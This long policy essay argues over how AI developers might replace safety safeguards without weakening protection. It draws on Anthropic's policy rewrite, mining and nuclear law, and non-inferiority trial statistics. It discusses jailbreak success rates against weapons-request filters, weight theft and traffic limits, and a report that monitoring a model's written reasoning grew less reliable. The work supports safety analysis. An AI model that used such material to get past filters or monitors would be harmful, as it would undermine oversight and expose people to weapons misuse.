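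Version 4 of the payment-card industry's security standard still lists changing the password every 90 days as one of two ways to protect an account that relies on a password alone.

A company that promised in 2009 never to drop any security measure on a list that included forced password changes would now have to violate the NIST guidelines to keep its promise. Dropping the forced changes would break the promise, but would probably make its users safer.

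### What Anthropic's old policy drew effort towards

The evidence from AI developers is thinner, and most of it comes from the developers themselves. In the most detailed account, Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard led to a concerted effort across the company, which in practice focused on a handful of measures, mainly limits on outbound network traffic. A model's weights fill very large files, so limiting how fast data can leave the network makes them slow to steal. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte takes more than eleven days to send, which gives the company a chance to notice the theft.

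Karnofsky considers these limits "a pretty good bet", though he thinks there is room for debate. He also credits the policy with building up Anthropic's overall capacity for security work. But he fears that Anthropic meanwhile underinvested in the small, dull improvements that make up much of ordinary security and help against many kinds of attack. Limits on outbound traffic make it harder to copy the weights, but they do much less against an intruder who wants to alter a system from inside.

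Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some believed that Anthropic had to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others believed that the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders, in which case he thinks Anthropic would probably have met it without the traffic limits. If he is right, the limits, which took so much effort, were unnecessary under one reading and insufficient under the other. They may still have made theft harder, but nobody could learn whether they had from a report that Anthropic "met ASL-3".

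This story is weaker evidence against measure-level rules than it first seems, because the ASL-3 standard set a level of protection and left the methods to the company. Outbound limits were not among the security controls that Anthropic published in October 2024 as its plans for the standard. Staff settled on them later, while trying to meet a requirement that they understood in different ways. An outcome-level rule can therefore also concentrate effort on a few prominent measures, particularly if nobody has said clearly what the outcome is. Under the outcome-level rule, though, Anthropic could change its priorities afterwards without removing a named safeguard from the policy.

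Karnofsky is also an interested party. He works for Anthropic, had pushed for the rewrite for about a year, and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. One commenter on his post complained that others had ignored his financial stake. His admission that Anthropic may have neglected ordinary security is somewhat more credible because it doesn't flatter his employer, but it also supports the change he wanted. He gives no figures that would let an outsider compare Anthropic's security before and after.

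Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, agrees that tying precise thresholds to precise safeguards led the company to set the wrong priorities. In comments that thezvi reproduces, he adds that the early policy drew too little feedback on whether the commitments were good for safety. Similarly, in the password case, an auditor could spend years checking that users changed their passwords without asking whether they should. Thomas and Karnofsky are colleagues, so his agreement isn't independent confirmation.

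In October 2024, for example, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy that listed the places where it might have fallen short. One was a change to its tests of autonomy, meaning a model's ability to carry out long tasks without help. The policy specified some placeholder tasks, and Anthropic had replaced them with tests that it believed better measured whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic listed the change because one could read the policy as requiring an amendment first.

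A more worrying item on the same list was that some tests had omitted basic ways of drawing out what a model can do, such as letting it reason in writing before it answers or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving these out can make a dangerous model look harmless, although Anthropic judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. Counting departures from the policy would give this weakness the same weight as the improved autonomy tests. Anthropic is the only judge of whether the new autonomy tests were better, but a strict measure-level rule would have required the old ones even if everyone had agreed they were worse.

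A third item on the list comes closest to safety theater. The first policy called for a buffer, so that testers would notice a dangerous ability before developers had scaled a model up by another factor of six. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish this buffer. It explained that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The buffer would have reassured someone reading the policy in 2023, but the company did not know how to provide it reliably.

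### When a working safeguard stops working

Some safeguards work well at first and then weaken without anyone changing them. NIST describes an example from login security, in which a user receives a secret code on both a computer and a phone, compares the two, and approves the login on the phone. Attackers learned to send so many requests that a tired user might approve one without looking, just to make them stop. NIST no longer accepts this method and requires users to transfer the code from one device to the other, which they cannot do without looking at it.

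AI safeguards can weaken as models change, even if attackers learn nothing new. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitoring a model's written reasoning had become less reliable for GPT-6 Astra. A developer can therefore keep this safeguard running even as it becomes less useful.

In both cases, a checklist would not show that the safeguard had weakened, because the safeguard is still in place. Under a measure-level rule, a developer could add a better safeguard alongside the weakened one, but the rule would not prompt it to look for one.

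### The case for naming measures anyway

Many critics of Anthropic's rewrite prefer fixed commitments, though they know these can be clumsy. One reason is that outsiders can check whether a named safeguard is running, whereas a company that promises only to manage risk well keeps most of the relevant facts to itself. In assessing the new policy, GovAI points out that Anthropic sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact from its reports. GovAI still came to view the rewrite fairly favourably, partly because it thought a frank policy was better than promises the company would not keep.

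Named measures also protect a company from its own reasoning. When a safeguard delays a profitable release, someone will always have an argument for dropping it, and may sincerely believe it. A commitment made earlier, under less pressure, settles the question in advance. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher whom thezvi quotes, argues that the whole point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when circumstances become unfavourable. Anthropic's later experience gives the critics some support. Karnofsky himself says that the old policy put pressure on the company's risk assessments, and one respondent objects that Anthropic relieved the pressure by committing to less.

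Karnofsky would like people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. That would be fair if outsiders could see the merits, but they usually can't, because the company holds the test results and knows how burdensome each safeguard is. A general suspicion of loosening is a crude substitute for that information, but it forces the company to explain itself. Thezvi argues that public anger at broken commitments was always what enforced them, and that missing a goal described as an aspiration provokes much less anger. Karnofsky has seen a milder version of the same pressure work inside Anthropic. After the company published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, staff considering a change would point out that they would have to justify it in the next update.

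The third argument for firm commitments is that they get work done that would otherwise wait. Karnofsky himself supplies the best evidence for this. He believes that without something like the old policy, Anthropic's models would be less resistant to jailbreaks (attempts to get around their safeguards). Researchers prioritized the filters against weapons requests largely because of pressure from the policy. Once researchers had invented the filters, engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers and keep the filters cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints from people whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, decide which customers could have exemptions, and make sure that partner companies ran the same filters. These people worked in different departments and had other priorities. A public commitment gave them a shared goal and gave the officer responsible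 for the policy a reason to intervene.

Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubts in his reply that the filters do much to hinder a serious attacker. Even if the filters are excellent, they don't show that a policy has to name its safeguards, because the ASL-3 standard required resistance to attack and Anthropic chose filters as the method. Anthropic did the work because the requirement was demanding and missing it carried a serious penalty. A performance figure with the same penalty might have prompted as much work.

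A commitment can also fail to protect anything because it demands more than the company can do. Many readers took Anthropic's old policy to mean that it would protect the weights of its future models against state-backed hackers. Habryka writes that he had told people for years that this was out of reach, and had predicted that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it. In February 2026 the company moved protection at that level into its recommendations for the whole industry. Habryka says the promise had already done harm by then, and recalls people who assumed that China would be unable to steal the most powerful models because Anthropic had committed to preventing it. But one respondent, who had discussed this level of security with funders and policy researchers, could not remember anyone citing Anthropic's policy. If Habryka is right, the promise was safety theater,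 because it reassured people about a protection that did not exist.

Karnofsky concludes that a commitment should be ambitious but achievable, and compares it to a runner who gets a better time by chasing a personal best than by chasing the world record. He also accepts that specific lists of safeguards make sense where people understand fairly well what belongs on them. He thinks this is at least moderately true of the ASL-3 protections Anthropic already runs, and much less true of whatever more capable models will need. That distinction is sensible, but it leaves Anthropic to decide which safeguards it understands well enough to name, and its critics want fixed commitments because they do not trust the company to make such decisions.

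## How does an outcome rule let a better safeguard replace a worse one?

Under an outcome-level rule, someone outside the company can also judge its safeguards. For decades, American law has let coal mines, other workplaces and nuclear plants replace required safeguards if the operator shows that people will be at least as well protected afterwards. In mines and other workplaces, a government official also has to agree first. Disputes over these replacements have sometimes lasted for years, and most of the questions they raised also arise when a developer wants to replace an AI filter.

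### What the laws require

Congress wrote detailed safety standards for underground coal mines into the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, but it knew that some would go out of date. Under section 101(c), the Labor Department can excuse a particular mine from a standard if the operator has an alternative that will "at all times guarantee no less than the same measure of protection". The department's Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) handles these requests, and its *What is a petition for modification?* explains that the operator asks to achieve the purpose of the standard by different means.

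The section also gives relief where the standard itself "will result in a diminution of safety to the miners". In *Rosebud Mining Company v. Mine Safety and Health Administration* (2016), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, illustrated this with a hypothetical rule that requires hand-operated lifts because electric ones could start a fire. In a very deep mine, a slow lift could stop miners from getting out in time. According to an earlier decision of the court, the official need only find that the standard is unsafe at that mine to grant relief on this ground, without weighing the net benefits of the replacement. An exception like this would have let the company that had promised to keep forced password changes drop them.

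The Act also restricts the regulator. When the department rewrites an industry-wide standard, the new version may not "reduce the protection" miners already have. This is an outcome-level non-regression rule, and courts enforce it. ELR's *United Steelworkers v. Mine Safety and Health Administration* (2019) summarises a case about a rule that made operators examine work areas before miners started work. MSHA amended the rule in 2018 and defended the change by relying on a duty to notify miners of hazards, but no such duty existed. The court struck the amendment down.

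Section 6(d) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 covers most other workplaces. An employer can depart from a standard if it shows that conditions will more likely than not be "as safe and healthful" as they would be if it complied. Its workers have a right to notice and a hearing.

The procedure is lighter for nuclear plants' emergency plans. Section 50.54(q) of the federal nuclear regulations, as published in the eCFR (the government's online edition), lets an operator change its plan without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if it keeps an analysis showing that the change does not reduce the plan's effectiveness. A change reduces effectiveness if it makes the operator less able to perform an emergency planning function. The operator may still make such a change if the NRC approves it first, but must explain why the plan will still meet the minimum requirements.

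The NRC may loosen these rules. In July 2026 it proposed a broad revision of reactor regulation, and its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* covers emergency preparedness. The NRC (2026) announced that performance-based emergency planning would become available to all types of reactor. A separate NRC draft, *Transformative Change to 10 CFR 50.54(q)*, would drop the "reduction in effectiveness" test and let operators make every change without prior approval.

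### From the old safeguard to the new one

The Emerald No. 1 coal mine in Pennsylvania shows how much can go wrong when one safeguard is meant to replace another. A conveyor belt carried its coal to the surface through a separate tunnel. Belts are a major source of friction and flame, so the 1977 standard kept air from the belt tunnel away from where miners cut the coal. Emerald did this partly with a canvas barrier. In 1982 it said the barrier was harming the airflow and asked to ventilate the working area with belt air, and to install carbon monoxide monitors that would warn miners of a fire early. The United Mine Workers union objected, and the dispute was still in court eight years later.

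Anyone replacing a safeguard first has to write down what the old one is for. In the D.C. Circuit's *United Mine Workers of America v. Mine Safety and Health Administration* (1987), the union argued that the standard existed to put a physical shield between miners and belt air, while Emerald and MSHA argued that it existed to protect miners from the products of a fire, by whatever means. On the union's definition, only another barrier could replace the barrier, so the outcome-level rule would work like a measure-level rule. A purpose like "keeping miners safe" is too broad, because almost anything could serve it. A useful statement of purpose names the threat and leaves the method open. An AI filter's purpose, for example, might be to stop people with basic training from getting help with a biological weapon.

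The statement should also cover what the old safeguard does incidentally. Rubbing belts can give off smoke that contains no carbon monoxide. The monitors could not detect this smoke, but the barrier would probably have kept some of it out. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back in *United Mine Workers of America v. Federal Mine Safety and Health Administration* (1990), partly because the official who approved the change had no good answer to this problem. Similarly, an AI company might use its filter's log of blocked requests to find accounts to ban. A new filter that blocked just as much but kept no log would leave the company less protected.

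Both the mining and the workplace laws compare the proposed safeguard with a baseline, which is the protection the standard would provide in the same place if the operator complied with it. An operator therefore cannot lower its baseline by neglecting the old safeguard, but it also does not have to make up for dangers that have grown for other reasons, such as the tripled attacks in the filter example.

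A replacement can create new dangers, however. In the D.C. Circuit's *United Mine Workers of America v. Federal Mine Safety and Health Admin* (1991), an Alabama mine operator wanted to run its cutting machinery at 2,300 volts instead of 995. The union feared that with more power the company would cut larger panels of coal, producing more dust and methane and lengthening escape routes. MSHA approved the new system but limited the panels to 900 by 10,000 feet, and the court upheld the approval. An AI developer might likewise use a better filter to justify releasing a more dangerous model. Whoever approves the filter could specify which models it is good enough for.

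The comparison between the old safeguard and the new one has to test the actual replacement under the conditions in which it will run. At Emerald, the official removed every limit on air speed, although the main study had tested the monitors only up to 300 feet per minute. In the Rosebud case, mine operators wanted to use battery-powered surveying instruments where a spark could ignite methane. Their expert had tested instruments he considered similar, but none of those named in the petitions. Similarly, testing a filter on last year's model doesn't show how well it will work on the current one. The next section covers the statistical question of how many attacks the test needs.

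False alarms also matter when comparing safeguards. The Emerald official had considered how often the monitors would miss a fire, but had ignored the union's evidence that they often gave false alarms. Miners who have heard many false alarms may ignore a real one, so the court told him to assess the problem. An AI filter gives a false alarm when it blocks a harmless request. These mainly annoy users, but they can also reduce safety if staff have to review so many that they overlook a real attack.

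Somebody then has to approve the change. For a mine, the operator files a petition, and MSHA investigates and proposes a decision. Either side can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge and then appeal to the Assistant Secretary of Labor. The operator has the burden of proof throughout, which can decide the outcome. Some of the surveying instruments carried a manufacturer's warning against using them in coal mines. The judge gave the warning no weight because the manufacturer could not explain it. The Assistant Secretary disagreed because the operators had to show that the instruments were safe. He still allowed the instruments on strict conditions, including that coal production stop while surveyors used them in the riskiest areas.

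The D.C. Circuit upheld those conditions in July 2016, more than seven years after the first petition. A developer waiting that long for approval would be protecting a 2026 model with a 2019 filter. The nuclear procedure is much faster, because the operator can act on its own analysis and report the change within 30 days of making it. But the regulator depends on the operator to recognise when a change reduces protection. Developers could make small adjustments this way but get outside approval before retiring a whole safeguard. They would also need a way to act at once when someone finds a serious hole in a filter, just as nuclear operators may depart from a licence condition in an emergency if a licensed senior operator approves.

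Neither the mining nor the nuclear provision requires the operator to run the old and new safeguards together for a while, but this is easy with software. At first, the old filter keeps blocking requests while the new one only records what it would have blocked. Suppose that in a month the old filter blocks 900 requests, the new one would have blocked 950, and 800 requests appear on both lists. Although the new filter would have blocked more requests overall, someone still has to read the 100 that only the old filter caught, because some may be dangerous. This trial cannot replace deliberate attacks on the new filter, because a request that gets past both filters appears on neither list.

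If the new filter does well, the developer can retire the old one, preferably in a way it can reverse. Emerald had already made its change when the court found gaps in the reasoning for the approval, and the judges left the approval in place while the official reconsidered. The developer can keep the old filter ready to switch back on and agree in advance what would make it do so, such as a set number of serious attacks getting through in a month.

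The last task is to keep a record of the replacement. Nuclear operators must keep records for three years of each change they make without approval. That is too short for a promise with no end date, because a company needs the old test results to judge the next replacement. The NRC draft that would abolish prior approval would also extend this period to the life of the plant, so that inspectors could examine changes afterwards. Records let an inspector find a bad replacement later, but people are exposed to the extra risk until then.

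### Judging each goal or the net effect

At Emerald, the monitors were better than the old heat sensors at detecting fires but worse than the canvas at keeping out smoke. Most replacements involve a similar trade-off. Whether the new arrangement is "equivalent" depends on whether a gain on one hazard can make up for a loss on another.

A goal-by-goal test does not allow this. For every hazard *i*, it requires that

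Pᵢ(new safeguards) ≥ Pᵢ(old safeguards)

where Pᵢ is the protection against that hazard. A net-effect test adds up the hazards and requires only that

total expected harm(new) ≤ total expected harm(old)

The biology-only filter from the first section passes the net-effect test if every success does equal harm, but it fails the goal-by-goal test on chemical weapons.

The mine workers' union wanted a rule stricter than either, and argued in 1987 that an alternative had to give the same kind of protection as the standard as well as the same degree. The standards together gave miners a barrier against smoke and a warning to escape, and the union did not want to trade one for a better version of the other. There is a good argument for this, because a barrier still helps if the warning fails. But in 1990 the D.C. Circuit said it did not believe Congress had wanted its standards to become "methodological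 fetishes". It pointed out that the union's reading would block any proposal to use belt air, even one that clearly made miners safer.

They accepted a two-step test that the Assistant Secretary had devised. First, the alternative must promote the specific goals of the original standard with "roughly comparable success". Second, after considering all its effects, the official must find that it would leave the mine at least as safe overall. A system that was useless against belt fires would therefore fail even if it improved airflow elsewhere in the mine, and so would a system that detected fires well but made the mine more dangerous overall.

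The wording of the first step has varied. Another 1991 decision, which the D.C. Circuit quoted in Rosebud, required the alternative to meet the original goals "with no less than the same degree of success", but the Alabama case of the same year repeats "roughly comparable". Suppose an old AI filter stops 96% of attacks seeking biological weapons and 96% of those seeking chemical weapons, while a new one stops 99% and 95%. The new filter is probably "roughly comparable", but it fails under the stricter wording until the developer raises its rate for chemical weapons to 96%.

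French railways have a principle nearer to the net-effect test, called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good"). Under this principle, as the European railway standard EN 50126 describes it, the overall risk of a new transport system must be no higher than that of a comparable existing one. "Globally" means that the designer can distribute the risk differently. A new metro could have more accidents at its doors if a large enough drop in collisions made up for them. This allows quite different designs, such as driverless trains, which might do worse on some hazard even if they are much safer overall.

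Railways can add up their risks because most of the harm is deaths and injuries, and operators have long records of both. AI developers have no such records for catastrophes, and the harms they worry about are hard to convert into a common unit. For example, someone would have to decide how many successful cyberattacks are as bad as one person getting real help with a pathogen. Whoever makes that decision can often determine whether a replacement safeguard passes, which leaves room for abuse.

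The nuclear rule on emergency plans avoids having to weigh gains in one kind of protection against losses in another. It treats a loss of ability to perform "an emergency planning function" as a reduction, which most naturally means that each function counts separately. On that reading, better training for plant staff would not make up for slower warnings to people living nearby.

However, a goal-by-goal test is stricter when the goals are divided more finely. If a developer has to match its old performance on each of fifty dangerous organisms, almost any new filter will fail because it does slightly worse on one of them. If "weapons" is a single goal, the test permits nearly as many trade-offs as GAMAB. For AI, it seems reasonable to keep biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks separate, because they can hurt people in different ways, and to allow trade-offs within each. A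 new biology filter could then be a little worse against one style of attack if it stopped more biological attacks overall.

### Replacing Anthropic's filters

Anthropic replaced its weapons filters in this way in about a year. The company's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original design, in which one classifier screened what the user wrote and another screened the model's answer as it appeared. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that judges each answer together with the conversation around it. A check that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more. The successor also uses probes, which are small classifiers that read signals from inside the model.

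| | Original, January 2025 | Successor, January 2026 | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 4.4% of computer-generated attacks succeeded, against 86% with no filter | One serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts by human testers | No |
| Search for a universal jailbreak, one method that works on nearly all questions | None in over 3,000 hours, against an early version | None in over 1,700 hours | Loosely |
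| Harmless requests refused | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filter | 0.05% of live traffic | Roughly |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% | Roughly |

The new filter clearly needs less computing power and appears to annoy fewer users. The refusal figures are not quite the same kind of measure, because the 2025 figure of 0.38% is an increase, and it amounts to only 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Cunningham and colleagues report a fortyfold cut in computation relative to an intermediate design, but the cut relative to the 2025 filter is about twenty-four-fold.

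The attack figures are much harder to compare. Dividing 4.4% by one in 198,000 would make the successor look nearly 9,000 times better, but that ratio is meaningless because the 2025 percentage is the share of attacks from a prepared set that succeeded, while the 2026 figure counts distinct weaknesses. Its 198,000 attempts include all the failed ones people made while searching for a weakness.

Whether an attack counts as a success also depends on how the answer is graded. Under the grading instructions in *Constitutional Classifiers*, an answer counts as material if it covers at least a set number of topics on a list. If the graders raise that number, the share of attacks counted as successful falls even though the filter hasn't changed.

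Another problem with the long search for a universal jailbreak in 2025 is that the testers attacked an early version that refused far too many harmless requests to be practical, while the 4.4% and the 0.38 points come from a later version. The surveying expert in the Rosebud case had made a similar substitution. A filter can always stop more attacks by refusing more requests, so a fair comparison has to hold the refusal rate constant. Cunningham and colleagues did this by calibrating their filters to a refusal rate of 0.1%.

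Under a measure-level rule that named the original classifiers, Anthropic could have added the successor but could not have switched off the old pair. Running all of them together would have required about 25% extra computing and wrongly refused up to 0.43% of requests. Protection might well have been better, but Anthropic would have lost nearly all the savings that made the new design attractive.

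Those savings can also improve safety. Suppose a company can afford to run an expensive filter on only half its traffic. Even if the filter is perfect, it does nothing about attacks in the other half. A cheap filter that covers all traffic and lets through 5% of attacks would be a large improvement. This benefit can count in the net-effect step of the mining test, provided that the company actually extends the filter to all its traffic.

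An outcome-level rule based on safeguard performance would have allowed the replacement if the new filter stopped at least as many attacks as the old one. It probably does, because its designers knew the old filter's weaknesses and set out to fix them. But if Anthropic had to prove equivalence, as a mine operator does, it could not use the headline figures in the table, because they come from different attacks, graded in different ways. It would have needed to run both filters against the same attacks, on the same model and at the same refusal rate. If the rule applied to each goal separately, it would also have needed separate results for biological and chemical weapons.

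If the rule covered residual risk, the successor would also have had to offset the growth in Anthropic's models' capability during 2025. None of the figures in the table measure that growth.

No outside body had to approve the replacement. Cunningham and colleagues thank the British and American governments' AI institutes and the research group FAR.AI for testing various versions of the system by attacking them, but only Anthropic decided whether the results were good enough.

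Anthropic later ran a contest between its automated attacker and the outside participants in its reward programme. The results could provide a better comparison if they were scored by filter generation instead, because they would then show whether each new filter resisted the automated attacker at least as well as the previous one.

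## What would show that a new safeguard protects as well as the old one?

If Anthropic ran both generations of its filter against the same attacks and found no significant difference in how many got through, it could not conclude that the filters protect equally well. An ordinary significance test measures the evidence against the assumption that there is no difference. A test with too few attacks can miss a difference even when one filter is much worse.

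Say testers try 50 attacks on each filter. The old filter lets through two (4%) and the new one lets through five (10%). This difference is not statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 4 percentage points in the new filter's favour to about 16 points against it.

FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, illustrates this problem with a trial comparing the blood thinner ximelagatran with the older drug warfarin. Patients on ximelagatran had 1.39 times the rate of strokes and related events of those on warfarin, with a confidence interval from 0.91 to 2.12. The interval includes 1, so the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier trials suggested, on a cautious estimate, that untreated patients would have about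 1.9 times warfarin's rate. The interval includes that figure too, so the trial could not rule out that ximelagatran had no effect.

### Making the developer disprove a loss

A **non-inferiority test** reverses the starting assumption. It treats the new safeguard as unacceptably worse until the data show otherwise. Let O be the share of attacks that the old filter really lets through, N the share that the new one lets through, and M the margin, the largest loss the test will tolerate. The hypothesis to reject is

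N − O ≥ M

and the claim to establish is

N − O < M

The developer calculates a 95% confidence interval for N − O and may replace the old filter only if the upper end of the interval is below M. The FDA applies the same rule to drugs. The rule has a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, the approximate chance that a filter worse by exactly M will pass.

The usual formula for the size of the test is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [O(1 − O) + N(1 − N)] ÷ [M − (N − O)]²

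Here n is the number of independent trials for each filter, and O, N and M are written as decimals. The one-sided error of 2.5% gives z₁ = 1.96. If the developer wants a 90% chance that a new filter with leak rate N will pass (the power), z₂ is 1.28.

If both filters let through 4% and the margin is 2 points, n is 10.51 × 0.0768 ÷ 0.0004, or about 2,020 trials for each filter. A 1-point margin raises this to about 8,070. The number also depends on how good the new filter is. With the 2-point margin, a new filter that lets through 3% has the same chance of passing with about 790 trials per filter, while one that lets through 5% needs about 9,030.

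Suppose the old filter lets through 81 of 2,020 attacks. If the new filter lets through 90, the upper end of the interval is about 1.7 points, and the new filter passes. If it lets through 100, the upper end is about 2.2 points, and the old filter stays, even though the difference between 81 and 100 would not be significant in an ordinary test.

If a filter stops all n attacks in a test, its leak rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This shortcut, called the rule of three, works because a filter with leak rate p stops n independent attacks in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A filter that stops 300 out of 300 attacks could therefore still have a leak rate of about 1%, which would let through about 30 attacks in a year with 3,000 serious attempts. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without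 a failure.

### How large a loss to tolerate

Someone has to choose the margin, because it can't be derived from statistics. If 3,000 people a year make serious attempts, a margin of two percentage points would allow a rise from 4% to 6%, which increases the number who succeed from 120 to 180. For a filter that lets through only 0.5%, the same margin would allow five times as many successes. A margin expressed as a ratio allows the same proportional increase whatever the starting rate, but it requires many more trials when leaks are rare.

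The FDA sets the margin in two steps. It first estimates the whole effect of the established drug from older trials against a placebo. It then decides how much of that effect a new drug may give up, which for heart drugs is usually half. For example, trials had shown that streptokinase, a treatment for heart attacks, reduced the death rate by at least 2.1 percentage points. A trial of a proposed substitute, reteplase, had to rule out a death rate 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase. It did, and the FDA approved reteplase.

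An AI company that copied this method would get a rule that is far too loose. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, 86% of attacks succeeded without a filter and 4.4% with one, so a replacement that kept half of that effect could let through 45%. The method is so permissive because FDA uses these trials to decide whether a new drug works, a less demanding test than whether it works as well as the old one. FDA warns that a successful trial rarely shows two drugs to be equivalent, and that a margin for equivalence would usually be smaller.

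A non-regression rule needs a margin, set in writing before the test, based on how many extra successful attacks people would accept. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, reports that some trials of stents and heart valves allowed wide margins although the new device offered no clear benefit, or only a theoretical one. A developer that wants a wider margin for a cheaper filter should first have to show that the benefit is real.

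### Could the test have found a difference?

Careless work in a trial tends to hide real differences between treatments. This hurts the sponsor of an ordinary trial, but it can help the sponsor of a non-inferiority trial, where the new treatment passes if it doesn't look much worse than the old one. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if just 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting a worse treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

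Testing filters mostly against unskilled attacks can hide a large difference between them. Suppose the old filter lets through 4% of skilled attacks and the new one 12%, while both stop every unskilled attack. If nine in ten of the attacks in the test are unskilled, the measured leak rates are 0.4% and 1.2%. The difference is only 0.8 points, so with enough trials the new filter will pass a test that allows its leak rate to be up to 2 points higher, although it lets through three times as many skilled attacks.

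A trial's assay sensitivity is its ability to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one. As *Through the looking glass* explains, a non-inferiority trial has no internal check on its assay sensitivity, and European regulators suggest adding a placebo group where possible. Giving patients a placebo is often unethical when the disease is serious. AI developers can avoid this problem by running the same attacks on an unfiltered model in a secure setting. If few attacks succeed even against that model, they were too weak to compare the filters.

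The placebo group also tests whether the old safeguard worked at all. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* points out that the comparison assumes good evidence for the old treatment. A company proves very little by showing that its new safeguard is as good as one that only looked protective.

### How small losses add up

A series of replacements can each pass a good test and together remove much of the protection. Suppose the developer replaces its filter five times and tests each new filter only against the one before it. If each filter's leak rate is 1 percentage point higher than the last, the rate rises from 4% to 9%. At 3,000 attempts a year, successes rise from 120 to 270, but every replacement passes because each increase is smaller than the 2-point margin.

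Larger tests do not prevent this creep. With 2,020 trials for each filter, the first replacement has only about a one in three chance of passing. With 9,030 trials, its chance rises to 90%, because a larger test can show more precisely that the loss is within the margin. The confidence interval for the loss might then run from 0.4 to 1.6 points, and the developer would know that the new filter was worse but could still install it.

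Medical researchers call the same problem biocreep. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, looked for it in 18 drugs that FDA had approved based on non-inferiority trials (*New Drug Approval*, 2010). It found no evidence of biocreep, although most of the margins were between 5 and 20 percentage points. But it warned that creep can happen even when every trial is well designed, because none of the trials compares the newest drug with a placebo. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment*, an observational study of registered and published trials, is less reassuring, as its title indicates.

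Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, used simulations to find when creep becomes likely. Each simulated series began with a trial of an effective drug against a placebo, followed by ten non-inferiority trials of new drugs. To pass, a new drug had to keep at least half the effect of the drug it was compared with. They ran 1,000 series for each set of assumptions and counted those in which a drug with little or no benefit was approved.

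When each drug's effect stayed constant from trial to trial, an ineffective drug was approved in at most 6% of series, and in many settings this never happened. When the share of patients who could benefit from this kind of drug fell steadily from 95% to 45%, the figure rose to 16.3% in the worst case, and trials with five times as many recorded events only reduced it to 10.2%. When new drugs also tended to be slightly weaker than the current standard, the share of series that approved an ineffective drug reached 23%. Ignoring the uncertainty about how well the standard drug worked raised that share to as much as 48%.

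The developer with five filters should not be reassured by the low figures, because most of these simulations compared each new drug with whichever approved drug appeared to work best. A weaker drug could therefore be approved without becoming the next standard. The developer, by contrast, always compares a new filter with its latest one, however weak that is.

### Stopping creep

FDA's 2016 guidance does not use the term "creep", but its rules for setting margins limit the problem. The comparison drug must have a well-defined effect, and the margin cannot exceed that drug's estimated advantage over a placebo. If margins were not tied to placebo in this way, five drugs in a row could each keep half of the previous drug's effect, and the fifth would have only about 3% of the original drug's effect. FDA officials also told GAO that later trials would most likely use the original comparison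 drug again, unless the newer drug had proved superior.

AI developers could do the same by fixing the original filter's performance as the baseline. They could also shrink the margin at each replacement, or require proof that each new filter is better than the last. The table shows what each approach would allow, starting from a filter that lets through 4%. Its limits ignore the small chance that a bad filter passes by luck.

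| Test for each replacement | Highest leak rate after five replacements | Prospects of a new filter that also lets through 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 2-point margin, against the previous filter | Just under 14% | 90% chance of passing with about 2,020 trials |
| 2-point margin, against the original filter | Just under 6% | 90% chance of passing with about 2,020 trials |
| Margin that starts at 2 points and halves each time, against the previous filter | Just under 8% | 90% chance of passing, but the fifth test needs about 516,000 trials |
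| Proof of superiority to the previous filter | Below 4% | Fails about 97.5% of the time, however many trials |

The shrinking margin is the least practical, because each halving of the margin quadruples the number of trials. Requiring proof of superiority is the safest, and it is feasible when the improvement is large. Showing that a filter that lets through 2% is better than one that lets through 4% takes about 1,520 trials of each filter. But this rule would block a replacement that protects exactly as well and costs far less to run. Allowing such replacements is one of the main reasons to prefer an outcome-level rule.

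A fixed baseline is the best of these for most replacements because it allows only one small loss in total, however many times the developer changes the filter. But if the third filter lets through only 1%, the fourth could go back to nearly 6% and still pass. The developer could prevent this by following the practice that FDA officials described and adopting the third filter as the new baseline once it had proved superior, so that the baseline moves only towards better protection.

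The comparison is easier with software than with drugs, because a developer can store every old filter and run them all against each new set of attacks. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* describes a similar solution for finding the shortest safe course of treatment. If researchers test ever shorter courses one after another, small losses of effectiveness can build up. Testing all the lengths in the same trial avoids this creep.

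### When the old safeguard has weakened

Even a stored copy of the original filter can become a bad baseline. Drug trials that compare a new treatment with an old one rely on the **constancy assumption**, that the old treatment works as well now as it did in the trials that established its value. The FDA gives the example of heart attack treatments. Patients' general care had improved, so fewer died even without the older clot-dissolving drug, and the drug could save fewer lives than before. A margin for how much worse a new drug could perform would have been too generous if it were based on the older drug's original benefit.

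Constancy fails for a filter when attackers learn how to get past it. Suppose the original filter let through 4% of serious attempts when the company made its promise. Two years later, people have shared so many ways to defeat it that it lets through 20%. A new filter that lets through 21% would pass a large enough test with a 2-point margin, even though it protects less well than the company promised. Out of 3,000 serious attempts, 630 would succeed, compared with 120 at the original rate.

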